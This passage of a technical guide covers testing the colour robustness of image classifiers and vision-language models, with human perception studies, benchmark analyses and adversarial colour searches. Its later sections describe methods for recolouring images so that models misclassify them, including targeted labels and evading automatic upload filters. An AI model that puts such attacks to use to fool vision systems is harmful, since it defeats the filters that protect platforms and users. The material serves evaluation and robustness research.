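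This suggests that people would find a pure change of hue easy, at least when naming faces. If so, a system that fails on such a change is less robust than people are. But the usual hue rotation in HSV also changes brightness, as with the green letter that vanished into its grey background, so people have to be tested on HSV-rotated images separately.

### A week behind inverting goggles

In the classic study of practice, *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image*, Stratton (1897) kept a diary while he looked at the world through a tube of lenses that turned the picture upside down and swapped left and right. He wore the lenses for 87 hours in all, according to *The world is upside down*, a history of later goggle experiments in Innsbruck. They covered only one eye and gave him a small field of view, and he wore patches at night.

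By the seventh day Stratton seldom reached in the wrong direction, but his hand often went too far or not far enough. On the eighth he still hesitated over which hand to use, and sometimes started with the wrong one. Up and down had given him less trouble than left and right. He suggests this is because a hand is easier to confuse with the other hand than with a foot. The new arrangement felt most natural while he was walking or rocking in his chair, and his old sense of where things were tended to come back when he sat still.

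Practice with the changed picture made Stratton temporarily worse at using the normal one. After he took the lenses off, he bumped into chairs because he turned the wrong way to avoid them, and he didn't know which hand to use for a door handle. The room seemed to swing when he moved his head, and still did slightly the next day.

Researchers still disagree about whether the world came to look upright. For Stratton, everything was right side up while he vividly felt his arms and legs to be where he now saw them. When the old feeling of where they were returned, he seemed to be looking at the scene from an upside-down body. He argued that a visual scene can't be upright or inverted by itself, only in relation to touch and movement. In *The myth of upright vision*, Linden, Kallenbach and colleagues (1999) used perceptual tests and brain scans to study people adapting to inverting spectacles,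 and concluded that their vision did not become upright. Degenaar (2014), in *Through the inverting glass*, traces the dispute to the metaphor of vision as an image that may or may not turn back to normal. He wore glasses that swapped left and right, and argues from that experience that a closer analysis of how seeing relates to movement can resolve the dispute.

A tester who compares answers or actions doesn't need to settle how the images look to the subject. Stratton's reaching improved regardless of how the room looked to him. Other animals may not improve, however. Linden and colleagues cite experiments in which cats with distorted visual input failed to adjust their behaviour and almost stopped using their eyes within a few days.

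### Living in a negative

Stuart Anstis, a perceptual psychologist, tried the same with reversed brightness. His chapter *Visual Adaptation to a Negative, Brightness-Reversed World* (1992) includes a diary of what he saw through a video camera switched to negative. At first the picture looked like nonsense. After a while he could pick out chairs and people's legs, but he mistook shadows for reflections or people. On an evening walk he thought it was still day, because the street lamps were black smudges and the light they cast looked like dark patches in snow.

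He also watched a man tap-dancing on television and followed every step without realising it was Bob Hope, whose face he knew well. He did recognise the boxer Cassius Clay, but in a commercial for a sports magazine, which gave him a strong hint. According to the diary, he could read a friend's smiles and frowns quite easily but found it hard to see who she was. Grady (1993), in *The Vision Thing*, a magazine article based partly on conversations with Anstis, reports instead that emotional expressions were hard to read. The two accounts can't both be true in general, and a diary isn't enough evidence to decide between them.

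According to Grady, Anstis spent three days seeing the world with its brightness reversed. When he switched back to a normal picture, he noted with relief that faces no longer puzzled him, which suggests that they had until then. If so, three days was too short to adapt to the reversal, at least for recognising people.

He also wrote in his diary that the narrow view through the camera bothered him more than the negative image did. He suggested a control in which somebody walks around with the same camera showing a normal picture. Without this control, a tester could mistake the effect of a poor display for the effect of the colours.

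### Six days with rotated colours

In *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, Grush, Jaswal and colleagues studied hue rotation in two subjects, both co-authors of the paper. A video camera on a bicycle helmet fed a laptop, which rotated the colours and sent the picture to sealed goggles. As a control, the subjects did every test in the same gear with the colours normal, before and after the rotation. One subject wore the gear for several hours a day for a week. The other, JK, wore it for six days without a break, sleeping in a blindfold and showering in the dark with his eyes closed.

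The goggles made red things look blue, green things red and blue things green. Grush and colleagues call this a 120° rotation, but in the notation H → H + δ it is a rotation by −120°, so a write-up should give the direction as well as the angle.

Colour constancy, the ability to see an object as having the same colour when the light or viewing angle changes, disappeared at first. Switching on an office lamp that normally made no visible difference changed the hue of everything in the room. Within a few days, both subjects had adapted and saw stable colours again. The one who took breaks then had stable colours with and without the rotation. JK lost his normal constancy without the rotation, and when he took the goggles off he spent several minutes flipping a light switch and watching the room change colour. His normal constancy returned within a few hours.

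Perception of hue did not adapt. Stop signs still looked blue and the sky green at the end. JK panicked twice because everything suddenly seemed normal and he thought the gear had broken, but his hand still looked purple, as it should under the rotation. He had stopped finding purple hands strange. His expectations about colour may also have shifted. People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey usually leave it slightly blue, apparently because they expect yellow. This bias averaged 3.5% saturation over JK's test pictures before the rotation and about 0.5% after it, although the broccoli picture did not fit this pattern. A timed test of colour words gave no reliable result.

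The subjects also rated pictures of food and of women before, during and after the rotation. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from each subject's mean, so 0 is an average picture.

| Pictures | Before | Start of rotation | End of rotation | Normal colours again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing dishes | 1.06 | −2.06 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| Unappealing dishes | −1.23 | −2.12 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
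| Attractive people | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Less attractive people | −1.49 | −1.30 | −1.44 | −1.50 |

All food looked about equally bad at first. The appealing dishes later regained about half of what they had lost, and the unappealing ones regained all of it. The gap between the two groups is more informative for a robot that has to choose food. It shrank from 2.29 to 0.06 and recovered only to 0.65 by the end of the rotation. It was still only 0.91 once colours were normal again, perhaps because the subjects were by then hungry for food that looked right, as JK was when he went to a salad bar.

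Attractiveness changed much less, presumably because it depends more on the shape of a face than on its colour. The same rotation severely disrupted one judgement and barely affected another in the same two people, so a human baseline for one task is of little use for predicting performance on another. Grush and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, something like a pilot study. Because there were only two subjects and both knew what they were testing, the ratings are a rough guide to the size of these effects.

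### Running a fair baseline

People should see the same image that the system receives, after all cropping and resizing. A person who sees the full photograph has more information than a network that receives only a small square from the middle of it. A colour test also needs participants with normal colour vision and a screen that shows the colours correctly.

People should choose from the same answers as the model. If a classifier has ten labels, people should get the same ten, so that both would score 10% by guessing. Bruce and Langton's pilot shows how much harder free naming can be than naming from a known list. If the model is a vision-language model, people should be asked the same question in the same words.

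The time limit should be the same for normal and changed images, and it should suit the system's task. If a robot has two seconds to react, people should have two seconds too. With more time, they can work out what they are seeing. Anstis compared his own effort to translating a foreign language word by word, and a short limit mostly prevents this. Response times are also worth recording, because people may slow down before they start making mistakes. Anstis planned to divide the time for negatives by the time for normal pictures, so that differences between the people shown in the pictures would matter less.

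The tester should not tell participants that some images are altered unless the model's prompt says so too. Bruce and Langton warned their students, so people who aren't warned might score below 55.4%. After one or two negatives, participants know that some images are altered and may start to correct for it, which a frozen classifier can't do. The tester should therefore give no feedback, put the images in random order and report results for each person's first altered image separately from the later ones.

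No participant should see the normal version of an image before the changed one, because the normal version would give the answer away. Bruce and Langton avoided this by splitting people into groups, so that each image was normal for some and changed for others. Gilad and colleagues instead showed the normal faces last, which let them score each person only on faces that person knew. The equivalent for a classifier is to score it only on images it gets right without the change.

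The number of people needed depends on how precise the result has to be. For n independent answers with a true accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Bruce and Langton had 112 answers per version, which gives a margin of about 9 percentage points at 55%. A margin of 5 points needs about 380 answers. Answers from one person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others, so adding people helps more than giving the same people more images. If each person gives seven answers with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6, to roughly 610 answers from 87 people.

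The write-up should compare losses as well as final scores. If a system drops from 95% to 60% on negative faces, its loss is about as large as the students'. The same drop on traffic signs would leave it far below human performance.

If developers have trained the model on changed images, the tester needs a second group of people who practise on such images with feedback. The tester should report how many examples the people and the model each received, and retest both on normal images after training. Stratton's collisions with chairs are a reason to check whether performance on normal images has got worse. The results from the subject who wore the colour goggles with breaks are a reason to try mixing normal and changed images during practice.

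## Testing image classifiers and vision-language models with fixed colour changes

After finding out how well people read the changed images, the tester runs the system on them. In the simplest test, the tester applies the same colour change to every image and compares the system's accuracy before and after.

### Negatives of digits, traffic signs and photographs

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues ran this test with negatives on small convolutional networks trained only on ordinary images. They used greyscale handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and 43 kinds of traffic sign from a German collection. The images were only 28 or 32 pixels on each side. Ten people also classified the traffic signs.

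| Images | Who or what answered | Ordinary images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Small network (LeNet-5) | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| Digits | Same network, with shifted and mirrored digits added in training | 99.3% | 12.4% |
| Photographs | Network with 5 layers | 78.2% | 38.6% |
| Photographs | Network with 9 layers | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Signs in colour | Network with 8 layers | 98.5% | 12.7% |
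| Signs in greyscale | Network with 8 layers | 98.1% | 12.3% |
| Signs in colour | Ten people | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| Signs in greyscale | Ten people | 98.0% | 96.4% |

On the colour signs, the network's accuracy fell by 86 percentage points and people's by about one, so missing information can't explain the network's failure. The comparison was reasonably fair, because people had to choose from the same 43 classes and weren't told that some signs would be negatives, though they did have a chart with a sample of each sign. The paper doesn't report how many signs each person sorted, so readers can't calculate a margin of error, but no plausible margin would account for a difference this large.

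Hosseini and colleagues think people notice the colours are useless and look for the most distinctive remaining feature, usually the shape. A blank octagon is enough to identify a stop sign, since no other sign in the collection has eight sides. This can't be the whole explanation, because many traffic signs are round and differ only in the symbol inside.

Testers should also compare scores on negatives with random guessing. Guessing gets about 3.8% of the signs right, so the sign network still recognised something. On the digits, guessing gets about 10%, and the network trained with shifted and mirrored digits scored barely higher. The first digit network answered 4 and 6 much more often than other digits. A tester should therefore count how often the system gives each answer, since a network that calls every digit a 4 would still get about a tenth of them right.

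The network trained on greyscale signs lost as much accuracy on negatives as the one trained on colour signs. A greyscale negative swaps light and dark but has no hue to reverse, so reversing the brightness is enough to cause the failure. Brightness reversal is also what makes faces in negatives hard for people to recognise. The sign results don't show whether changing only the hue would have made the colour network fail.

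Developers often use *data augmentation*, adding altered copies of the training images so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant differences. When Hosseini and colleagues added shifted and mirrored digits, accuracy on ordinary digits stayed the same, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.7% to 12.4%. They repeated the experiment several times with similar results. They attribute the drop to the network fitting the look of the training images even more closely, but they didn't test this separately. Mirroring is also an odd choice for digits, since people don't write them backwards.

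Whatever the cause, ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem with negatives. During training, accuracy on ordinary images levelled off, while accuracy on negatives tended to get worse. Two saved versions of one network can therefore score equally well on the usual test but differ on negatives, so the tester needs the exact version that will be used.

Also surprisingly, the networks kept the largest share of their accuracy on negatives of photographs, although photographs were the hardest collection to begin with. The nine-layer network kept 57%, compared with 13% for the colour sign network. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to variety in the training images. CIFAR-10 contains birds of many colours, so a network can't rely on any one colour, while every stop sign is the same red. This is plausible, but the collections also differ in number of classes and image complexity. A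 proper test would train the same network twice on the same objects, once with varied colours and once without.

Hosseini and colleagues introduced the term *semantic adversarial example* for images, such as these negatives, that differ greatly from the originals and that people still recognise but the model misclassifies.

### Why a linear classifier has to fail on negatives

For the simplest classifiers, failure on negatives follows from arithmetic. A linear classifier has one weight per pixel for each class. It multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds up the products to get a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white, so that mid-grey is 0. A negative then turns every value u into −u. The score of class k is

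s_k(u) = Σ w_kj u_j

where j runs over the pixels, so s_k(−u) = −s_k(u). Every score changes sign. If an image of a 3 gives scores of 2.1 for "3", 0.4 for "8" and −1.7 for "5", its negative gives −2.1, −0.4 and 1.7. The class that came first now comes last, and the classifier answers "5".

*Symmetry constrained machine learning* (Bergman, 2019) shows that the same happens in a network of several layers if its units apply the function tanh and have no bias terms (constants added to each sum). Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the change of sign passes through each layer to the final scores.

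Let R be the accuracy on the original images and R′ the accuracy on their negatives. The classifier gets the negative of every image it had right wrong, so R′ can't exceed 1 − R. This gives

R + R′ ≤ 1

Accuracy on negatives is usually far below this limit. A negative is classified correctly only if the correct class had the lowest score on the original, and a good classifier with ten classes rarely ranks the correct one last. In Bergman's experiment with digits of 8 by 8 pixels, accuracy fell from 84% to 0.1%, while the limit was 16%.

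An accuracy of 0.1% is also far below the 10% that guessing would achieve. The network still extracts information about the correct class from the negatives, since it gives that class the lowest score for 84% of them. If a system's accuracy is far below chance, the tester should check where the correct answer ranks before concluding that the system can't read the image.

More training data doesn't remove the limit. If R and R′ add up to at most 1, their average is at most 50%. When Bergman trained his network on both versions, it reached only 12% and 9%.

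Most classifiers have bias terms, but in a linear classifier these raise the limit only slightly. Suppose each class k has a constant b_k, and the pixels add D more to the score of the correct class k than to that of another class l. For class k to score higher than l on both the original and the negative, D + b_k − b_l and −D + b_k − b_l must both be positive. Adding the two conditions gives b_k > b_l. The correct class must therefore have a larger constant than every other class, so a linear classifier can get both versions right only for images of a single class. With ten equally common classes, R + R′ is at most 1.1. The limit is the same if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, because moving the zero point from mid-grey to black only changes the constants.

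Networks with several layers can avoid this limit. Many use units that set negative sums to zero, so reversing the sign of the input doesn't simply reverse the sign of the output. Bergman adds that a deep network may amplify the effect of even tiny bias terms. His own network was shallow. When he trained it only on ordinary digits, its accuracy still fell from 81% on those to 2% on inverted ones, even with bias terms. When he trained it on both versions, it reached 68% and 69%, which add up to well over 100%.

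Another solution is to give the classifier features that stay the same when every pixel changes sign, such as the product of two pixels, since (−a)(−b) = ab. Bergman fed his networks the product of each pixel and its right-hand neighbour. They scored 84% without bias terms and 87% with them, and must score exactly the same on negatives.

For the networks from 2017, the two accuracies add up to 134% for the first digit network, 132% for the deepest photograph network and 111% for the colour signs. All three sums exceed 100%, so the simple derivation doesn't explain why these networks failed. They failed because of the weights they had learned. The sum for the digit network trained with shifted and mirrored images is 112%, about the most that a linear classifier with bias terms could reach.

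### Nine networks under hue rotation

A hue rotation doesn't systematically swap light and dark, so the argument about signs doesn't apply to it, and how much it harms performance has to be measured. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) compared nine versions of ResNet-34 (a 34-layer convolutional network) that differed mainly in how they were trained. They rotated the hue of the ImageNet validation images in 36° steps, from 0° to 324°.

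They give average accuracies for six of the nine networks, but these averages overstate accuracy on rotated images because they include the unrotated images as one of the ten angles. For the standard network, the average over the nine rotations is (10 × 61.8 − 73.9) / 9 = 60.5%. The table gives averages corrected in this way for all six.

| Training | Ordinary images | Average of nine rotations | Loss in points | Greyscale |
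|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 48.9% | 17.1 | 49.5% |
| Standard | 73.9% | 60.5% | 13.4 | 62.4% |
| With random noise | 74.4% | 61.3% | 13.1 | 63.3% |
| With restyled images | 72.2% | 61.2% | 11.0 | 62.5% |
| With labels and an event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 | 64.6% |
| With an event-camera teacher only | 53.5% | 52.3% | 1.2 | 52.6% |

The network that lost the most under hue rotation had undergone *adversarial training*, which is meant to make a network robust by training it on images with small crafted distortions. Hue rotation changes many pixels by much more than these distortions do, so robustness to the distortions needn't carry over. Kihara and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that adversarial training may even make a network rely more on colour because it discourages the use of fine texture.

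The restyled images come from Stylized-ImageNet, in which a program has replaced the texture of each photograph but kept the shapes. When a picture combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, the network trained on these images classified by shape in 43% of its decisions, compared with 21% for the standard network. But it lost only slightly less than the standard network under hue rotation. The adversarially trained network relied on shape even more often, in 57% of its decisions, and lost the most. Relying on shape rather than texture is therefore poor evidence that a network can do without colour.

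An *event camera* records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so its data contain no colour. Kihara and colleagues used a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures as the teacher for two student networks, which were trained on ordinary colour photographs. One student learned to reproduce only the teacher's class probabilities, and the other also learned from the usual labels. Both students lost much less accuracy than the standard network.

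The last row of the table shows why a report should give accuracy as well as the loss. The student that learned only from the teacher lost just 1.2 points, but it started with such low accuracy that the standard network still beat it on rotated images, by 60.5% to 52.3%. The student that also learned from labels is the better choice if the camera's colours are unreliable, but the standard network is more accurate if they are reliable.

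Removing colour lowers the standard network's score by 11.5 points, and replacing it with wrong colours lowers the score by only about two more. For the other five networks, the rotation and greyscale columns differ by about two points or less. This suggests that, on average, the networks do worse mainly because they lose the help of correct colours, and that wrong colours do little extra harm. Even the remaining difference may not be due to colour, because rotation in HSV also changes the brightness of some edges.

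An average can hide differences between angles and between images, though. The standard network's accuracy dropped sharply at certain angles. Wrong colours may also mislead a network on some images and happen to help on others. A tester can check for this by comparing the answers image by image and counting how many were right in greyscale but wrong after rotation.

People might also lose some of the 13 points that the standard network lost, because ImageNet includes closely related classes that they could confuse if the colours were wrong. The study has no human baseline. The results also come from one fairly old network design, with each version trained from a single random starting point. Kihara and colleagues retrained the standard network for longer with more modern methods. It then scored 75.9% on ordinary images and 64.0% over the nine rotations, so better training reduced the loss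 only from 13.4 points to about 12.

### ColorBench and its all-or-nothing score

For a vision-language model, the tester needs questions whose answers don't depend on colour, such as "How many chairs are there?" *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a colour benchmark for 32 models, includes a test of this kind with 493 photographs, each with a multiple-choice question.

The researchers rotated the hue by 90°, 180° and 270° in each of three regions, making nine changed versions of each photograph. The regions were the whole image, the object that the question is about, and the largest area unrelated to the question. If a model fails only when the object changes colour, it probably uses that colour to recognise the object. If it fails when only the unrelated area changes, something irrelevant is affecting its answer. People then removed edits that looked unnatural or made hardly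 any difference, so the scores may not apply to images that look less natural.

A model gets a point for a photograph only if it answers correctly on the original and on all nine changed versions, so the score is a worst-case accuracy for those changes. It can be much lower than the accuracy on individual images, even if errors are rare. If a model is right 95% of the time and its errors on the ten images are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

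The errors are not independent, because all ten images show the same scene. If a model can't count the chairs in one version, it will probably fail in others too. A score of 60% could mean that the model fails on all ten versions of 40% of the scenes, which gives an average accuracy of 60%, or that it fails on only one version of each of those scenes, which gives 96%. A score of S is compatible with any average accuracy from S to 0.9 + 0.1S. The table gives this range for some of the models. "Step by step" means that the prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

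| Model | ColorBench score | Average accuracy if errors were independent | Possible range of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% | 90.9% | 38.7–93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 92.6% | 46.2–94.6% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 69.9% | 96.5% | 69.9–97.0% |
| Gemini-2-flash | 70.7% | 96.6% | 70.7–97.1% |
| Gemini-2-flash, step by step | 73.6% | 97.0% | 73.6–97.4% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% | 98.5% | 86.2–98.6% |

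These are the lowest and highest scores in the benchmark, along with those of the two commercial models. The lowest and highest differ by nearly 48 points, but that gap would correspond to less than 8 points of average accuracy if the errors were independent. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, is probably nearer the bottom of its range, since it may well fail on many of the original photographs.

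The score can't separate that kind of failure from sensitivity to colour. A model that answers half of the original questions correctly and never changes its answer scores 50%. So does a model that answers 90% of them correctly but then fails on some recoloured version of 40% of the scenes. Reducing sensitivity to colour would help only the second model, because the first needs better vision in general. Liang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the original photographs separately, so readers can't tell which problem a given model has. A tester who reuses the benchmark should report that accuracy and the share of initially correct answers that become wrong for each region and angle.

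If the correct options are evenly spread over four letters, a model that always answers "A" regardless of the picture still scores about 25%. Random variation can lower a model's score, because many models generate their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question about the same image. The tester should therefore also show each original photograph ten times and calculate the same score. If a model gets only 80% without any colour change, the recolouring can't be responsible for the other 20 points.

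Larger models generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and score. There were exceptions even within a family, as InternVL2 scored 78.7% with 40 billion parameters and 68.6% with 76 billion. GPT-4o scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has only three billion parameters and scored 63.7%. But GPT-4o beat it by 52.9% to 41.1% on the benchmark's other questions, which are about colours, so being good at those questions evidently doesn't make a model good at ignoring colour.

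Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 23.7 points and Gemini-2-flash's by 2.9. Liang and colleagues found this surprising, since only the colours had changed, and suggest that reasoning makes the models more confident in the correct answer. A simpler possibility is that reasoning improved the answers on all the images, including the originals. If errors were independent, GPT-4o would have needed to improve by only about four points per image to produce its gain. Without the accuracy on the original images, we can't tell which explanation is right. The experiment does show that a test result depends on the prompt as well as the model, so the tester should use the same prompt as the finished product.

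The researchers also converted images to greyscale, but only for the questions about colour. This removes the information that these questions need, so it tests whether models use colour where they should. Accuracy fell in most tasks, which indicates that they do. It rose for most models on colour illusions and on finding camouflaged animals, where colour is misleading. Greyscale may therefore make it easier for a system to find camouflaged objects, rather than test how well it copes with harder images.

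Three people answered a sample of the colour questions, but none answered questions about the recoloured photographs. People would probably do well on them, but without a baseline it isn't clear how far 86.2% is below human performance. The newest model in the study, an April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3, answered only the colour questions, scoring 66.4% overall compared with 57.4% for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. Several generations of models have appeared since, so anyone choosing a model now would need to rerun the test.

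### Reading numbers made of coloured dots

In the tests so far, a system can succeed by ignoring colour. But Ishihara plates, the dot patterns that eye doctors use to test for colour blindness, show a number in dots of one colour among dots of another, so the viewer has to use colour to find the number.

Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) generated such patterns with two-digit numbers or with pairs of letters and digits in *HueManity*. In May 2025, they tested nine models on 1,000 images of each type. The best, GPT-4.1, read 33.6% of the numbers and 3.0% of the pairs. Sixteen people with normal colour vision, who each saw 100 images of each type, read 99.4% and 93.3%. A ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, reached 96.5% and 94.5% after training on 2,000 examples, so standard computer vision is enough to read the images.

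The researchers also showed the models the same characters in plain white on black. GPT-4.1 read all of the numbers and 80% of the pairs, so most of its difficulty with the patterns did not come from recognising characters. Shrinking the patterns from 900 to 300 pixels on each side raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on 100 images from 34% to 49%, and its smaller version's from 18% to 39%. Grover and colleagues compare this to squinting, which blurs the separate dots and makes the overall shape stand out. If they are right, part of the problem is the clutter of dots rather than the colour.

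*ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 500 patterns and nine slightly older models. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, read 34.4% of the numbers. When the researchers removed the background dots, leaving only the number, it read 96.6%. On a sample of ten full patterns, twenty people scored 89%, while GPT-4o-mini got three right.

A poor result on dot patterns doesn't predict a poor result on recoloured photographs. In ColorBench, which includes both, InternVL2.5-78B had the highest score on recoloured photographs but identified only 28.7% of the dot patterns. GPT-4o identified 58.6% of the patterns, although its score on the photographs was among the lowest. The choice of test depends on the model's job. Dot patterns are more relevant to a model that reads colour-coded maps, which has to separate shapes by colour, than to one that counts chairs.

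The wording of the question can also determine the result. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether a particular number was in the picture. Qwen2-VL-72B almost always answered yes, so it was right 96.6% of the time when the number was there but only 7.6% of the time when it wasn't. Asked openly which number the picture contained, it was right in 3.6% of cases. Claude 3 Haiku nearly always answered no. A yes-or-no test therefore needs equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are yes and no, and the tester should report accuracy separately for each.

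## Searching for the colour change that does most harm

A fixed test uses colour changes that the tester chose in advance, whereas a search program tries many changes on each image and stops as soon as one produces a wrong answer. A system can do well in a fixed test and very badly in a search.

Let A(c) be the system's accuracy when every image gets the change c. For a list of allowed changes, a tester can report the mean of A(c), the lowest A(c), or the worst-case accuracy over the whole list. These figures always come in the same order:

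worst-case accuracy ≤ lowest A(c) ≤ mean of A(c)

In the earlier example of twelve hue rotations that each spoil a different five images out of a hundred, the lowest A(c) and the mean are both 95%, but the worst-case accuracy is 40%. A tinted cover that stays on a camera changes every image in the same way, so the lowest A(c) is the figure to use for the worst possible cover. Worst-case accuracy is the right figure if somebody can choose a different change for each image, for instance by editing photographs before uploading them to a site that filters them automatically.

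If there are only a few possible colour changes, the program can try them all. Hue and saturation vary continuously, so the program can only sample their values and may miss a harmful change. Accuracy after a search is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. Low accuracy is strong evidence of fragility, but high accuracy may only mean that the search was weak.

### The two conditions

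Hosseini and Poovendran write the aim of the search as two conditions. Given an image x, the program looks for a changed image x* such that

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

where Ω(x) is what people see in the image and F(x) is the model's answer. An image that meets both conditions is a semantic adversarial example. Without the condition on people, the program could simply return a black square.

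A program can quickly check the model's answer but not what people see. Its designers therefore limit it to colour changes that they expect won't stop people recognising the object. Hosseini and Poovendran chose shifts of hue and saturation because people tend to name objects by shape rather than colour. Their paper shows examples in which the object is easy to recognise, but they didn't ask people to name the images.

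A search through many recoloured versions of an image returns one that the model misread, and people may also find that version unusually hard. The tester should therefore run the human baseline on the images that the search returned, not on random recolourings.

Hosseini and Poovendran also count any original image that the model gets wrong as an adversarial example with zero perturbation. The write-up therefore has to include the accuracy on the original images, as with ColorBench.

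### A thousand tries with two numbers

The 2018 search adds the same hue shift and the same saturation shift to every pixel in an image, leaving the brightness value V unchanged. The hue shift can range from zero to a full turn. The saturation shift is zero on the first try, and its permitted size then grows steadily, reaching half the full range by the 500th try. This favours small saturation shifts, which look more natural. The search stops when the model's output changes or after 1,000 tries. It uses only the model's outputs, not its weights, so it also works on systems that the tester can't look inside.

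On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the search cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a second network, trained to withstand small distortions, fell from 87.3% to 8.4% (8.6% in the paper's introduction). VGG16 still classified 6.1% of the images it had first classified correctly, and the second network 9.6%, so the special training helped very little. A VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images did far better, at 69.1%.

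More than 14% of the images fooled VGG16 on the first try, which used a random hue shift and no change in saturation. After 1,000 tries, 6% still had not fooled it. If every image had the same 14% chance of fooling the network on each try, only 6% would have been left after about 19 tries, and none after 1,000. The images therefore differ widely, with some fooling the network under a large share of the shifts and others under almost none. An image that fooled it under even 0.3% of the shifts would have had only a 5% chance of lasting all 1,000 tries.

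The first try involves no selection, so it also roughly measures average performance. If the 14% refers to images that VGG16 originally classified correctly, the network's accuracy is about 80% under one random hue rotation, compared with 5.7% when the colours are chosen by search. Part of the gap comes from saturation, which only the later tries change.

An attacker may want one particular wrong answer, such as "truck" for a picture of a frog. Hosseini and Poovendran got the wrong answer they wanted for 35.4% of the pairs of image and wrong label by changing only the image's colours. Each image has nine possible wrong labels, so recolouring can produce about three of them on average.

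### One colour function for all pixels

Hue rotation shifts every hue by the same angle. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) allow any function that maps one colour to another, as long as pixels of the same colour all change in the same way. For example, a function might make reds slightly lighter and greens slightly bluer. Their method, ReColorAdv, limits how far each colour may move and penalises functions that move similar colours in different directions. In RGB, each channel value may change by about 25 on the scale from 0 to 255. This is about three times the usual limit of 8 for distortions that change each pixel separately, but far less than the change a hue rotation can cause.

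ReColorAdv calculates how a small adjustment of f would alter the network's scores, moves f in the most harmful direction and repeats this 300 times. This requires access to the network's weights. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of a 32-layer network from 92.2% to 5.9%. When it worked in CIELUV, a colour space that follows human vision more closely, the accuracy fell to 3.0%. A search that can use an ordinary network's weights can therefore break it without large colour changes.

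Networks trained against small distortions did better here than in the 2018 search. One trained with TRADES kept 59.2% of its original 84.4%. The networks and searches differ in several ways, but a likely reason is that ReColorAdv's limited shifts are more like the training distortions than a half-turn of the colour wheel is. A claim that a network is "robust to colour changes" is hard to judge without knowing the size of the changes.

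Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a network on greyscale images, and ReColorAdv still cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%. The function f can change a colour's lightness, and that change remains in greyscale. A failure under ReColorAdv therefore doesn't show that a network relies on hue.

"Functional Adversarial Attacks" also combines ReColorAdv with separate changes to each pixel, and proves that the combination allows images that neither method allows alone. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 0.8, one method may darken the whole image by up to 10%, and the other may change each pixel by up to 0.03. Together they can turn the pixels into 0.72 and 0.75. Darkening alone would keep the two equal, and separate changes alone couldn't go below 0.77.

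The TRADES network was 59.2% accurate against ReColorAdv, 53.6% against separate pixel changes and 22.0% against both together. If the two caused failures independently, accuracy against both would be about 38%. A system that withstands each search separately still needs testing with a combined search if both changes can occur in use.

The same experiments show that a search can miss failures. One network scored 2.7% when the program could only shift pixels slightly sideways, but 4.6% when the program could also change colours and single pixels. Allowing more changes can't raise the true worst-case score, since the program could leave the extra ones unused. The broader search evidently missed some failures that the simpler one had found, probably because more settings are harder to optimise at once. A tester who runs several searches should therefore count an image as a failure if the network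 failed on it in any of them.

### Which parts of a picture may change

*ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) limits its search to colours that look plausible, so it may turn a wall purple but not a face. A separate network first divides the picture into regions. People keep their colours, plants may take colours between green and yellow, and water and sky may take colours between green and blue. Everything else may take any colour, although its lightness in a colour space like CIELAB stays the same. The program then tries random colours, starting with small changes and gradually allowing larger ones.

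On ImageNet photographs, ColorFool changed three networks' classifications of 92% to more than 99% of the images. A version without the rules for people, plants, water and sky did at most about three percentage points better, so the attack hardly depended on giving odd colours to the regions where they stand out most. But because the rules protect only those four kinds of region, ColorFool may turn a stop sign or a school bus any colour, even though people have firm expectations about both.

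Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran the search 500 times on each of thirteen images. For some images, every run found a recolouring that the network misclassified, usually after few tries, and most runs on a given image ended in the same wrong answer. The outcome seems to depend more on the image than on chance, which fits the uneven pattern in the 2018 results.

Adding two defences against small distortions to a network cut the success rate of a standard small-distortion attack from 97% to 50%. The success rate of the 2018 hue-and-saturation search rose from 87% to 97%, and ColorFool succeeded almost every time with or without the defences.

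In *Natural Color Fool*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take colours from photographs of real scenes instead of from rules. They collected twenty typical palettes for each of 150 kinds of region, such as car or mountain. The program picks a palette for each region in the picture and mixes the palettes in proportion to the regions' areas. It then recolours the whole image with one formula to match the mixture's average colour and spread of colours. Because the formula applies to every pixel, a colour that suits a car can end up on an animal, so the picture can look unrealistic even when the palettes are realistic.

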